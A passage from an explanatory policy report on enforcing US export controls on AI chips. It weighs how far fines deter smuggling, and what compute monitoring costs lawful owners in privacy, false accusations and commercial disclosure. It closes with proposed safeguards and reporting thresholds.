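BIS's civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which it cites as a sign that companies now take the rules more seriously. Kessler says too many businesses used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business". But the total rises when officials catch more violations, companies commit more of them, or one large case ends, so it can't show how many smugglers gave up.

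To deter smuggling, fines have to be large enough to offset the profits. The broker who sold $103 million worth of chips at about double the manufacturer's price made up to $53 million. If investigators caught a quarter of such brokers and fined them twice the value of the sale, the expected fine would be $51.5 million, about the same as the profit. If they caught a tenth, it would be $20.6 million. A prison sentence adds to the deterrent, but not for someone beyond the reach of US courts.

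Attackers are hard to deter this way. A foreign intelligence service doesn't fear a fine, and an extortion gang already risks prison for its main business. Their suppliers have more to lose, although deterrence doesn't work on a supplier whose sale is legal. It therefore probably works best when the attacker depends on a reputable distributor or data centre breaking the law.

### What monitoring costs everyone else

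Investigators will also accuse innocent people and companies. Singapore's police impounded the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, in June 2025 and returned it eight months later, after finding insufficient evidence that she had committed offences involving the server declarations. However, they gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role. The US restricted list is based on risk, and a company on it will probably be refused licences for American technology even if no court ever finds that it broke the law.

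Lawful owners also have to reveal a lot about themselves. A competitor could infer a company's plans from a list of its chips and sites, and detailed power readings may show when the company is training a new model. Harack and colleagues see the same conflict between governments, since the information a state discloses to prove it is keeping an agreement can also expose its military secrets. In the example of 10,000 sites, officials would be watching 9,995 lawful sites to find five unlicensed ones. A government could use the same records to find the computers of a critical newspaper or rival party it wanted to pressure.

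Chip companies and their trade groups mostly object on commercial grounds. Industry executives say that compulsory tracking would discourage exports, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman writes that he voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He fears the same for chips and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

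The satellite example is a fair warning about rules that make American products harder to buy. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence against monitoring, because they come from a market where the United States has restricted the sales themselves. A buyer in Brazil who can still get Nvidia's chips but has to report their location faces a much smaller burden.

That burden could grow. In *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Powers (2026) warns that BIS is concentrating on enforcement while talking less to industry. BIS's budget request also includes no plan to clear the backlog of licence applications, so honest buyers may face more checks without quicker answers.

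Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards. Inspectors could use technology that confirms compliance without revealing a company's models or data. Both sides would examine any monitoring device before installing it, and several parties would have to approve an enforcement action, so that no single government could use the system to shut down a rival's computers. Whistleblowers would report privately and only about a narrow set of violations. The Atlantic Council article suggests that a trusted third party could monitor chips alongside BIS and the manufacturer. Its author works for a risk-compliance firm, the kind of business that might be hired to do this.

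Baker and colleagues set a high threshold of thousands of chips for several months. This is the simplest protection for universities, small companies and private citizens, because officials would never collect their data. It would also miss an attacker with 750 chips. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that attacker would cover many more lawful owners and cause more false alarms.
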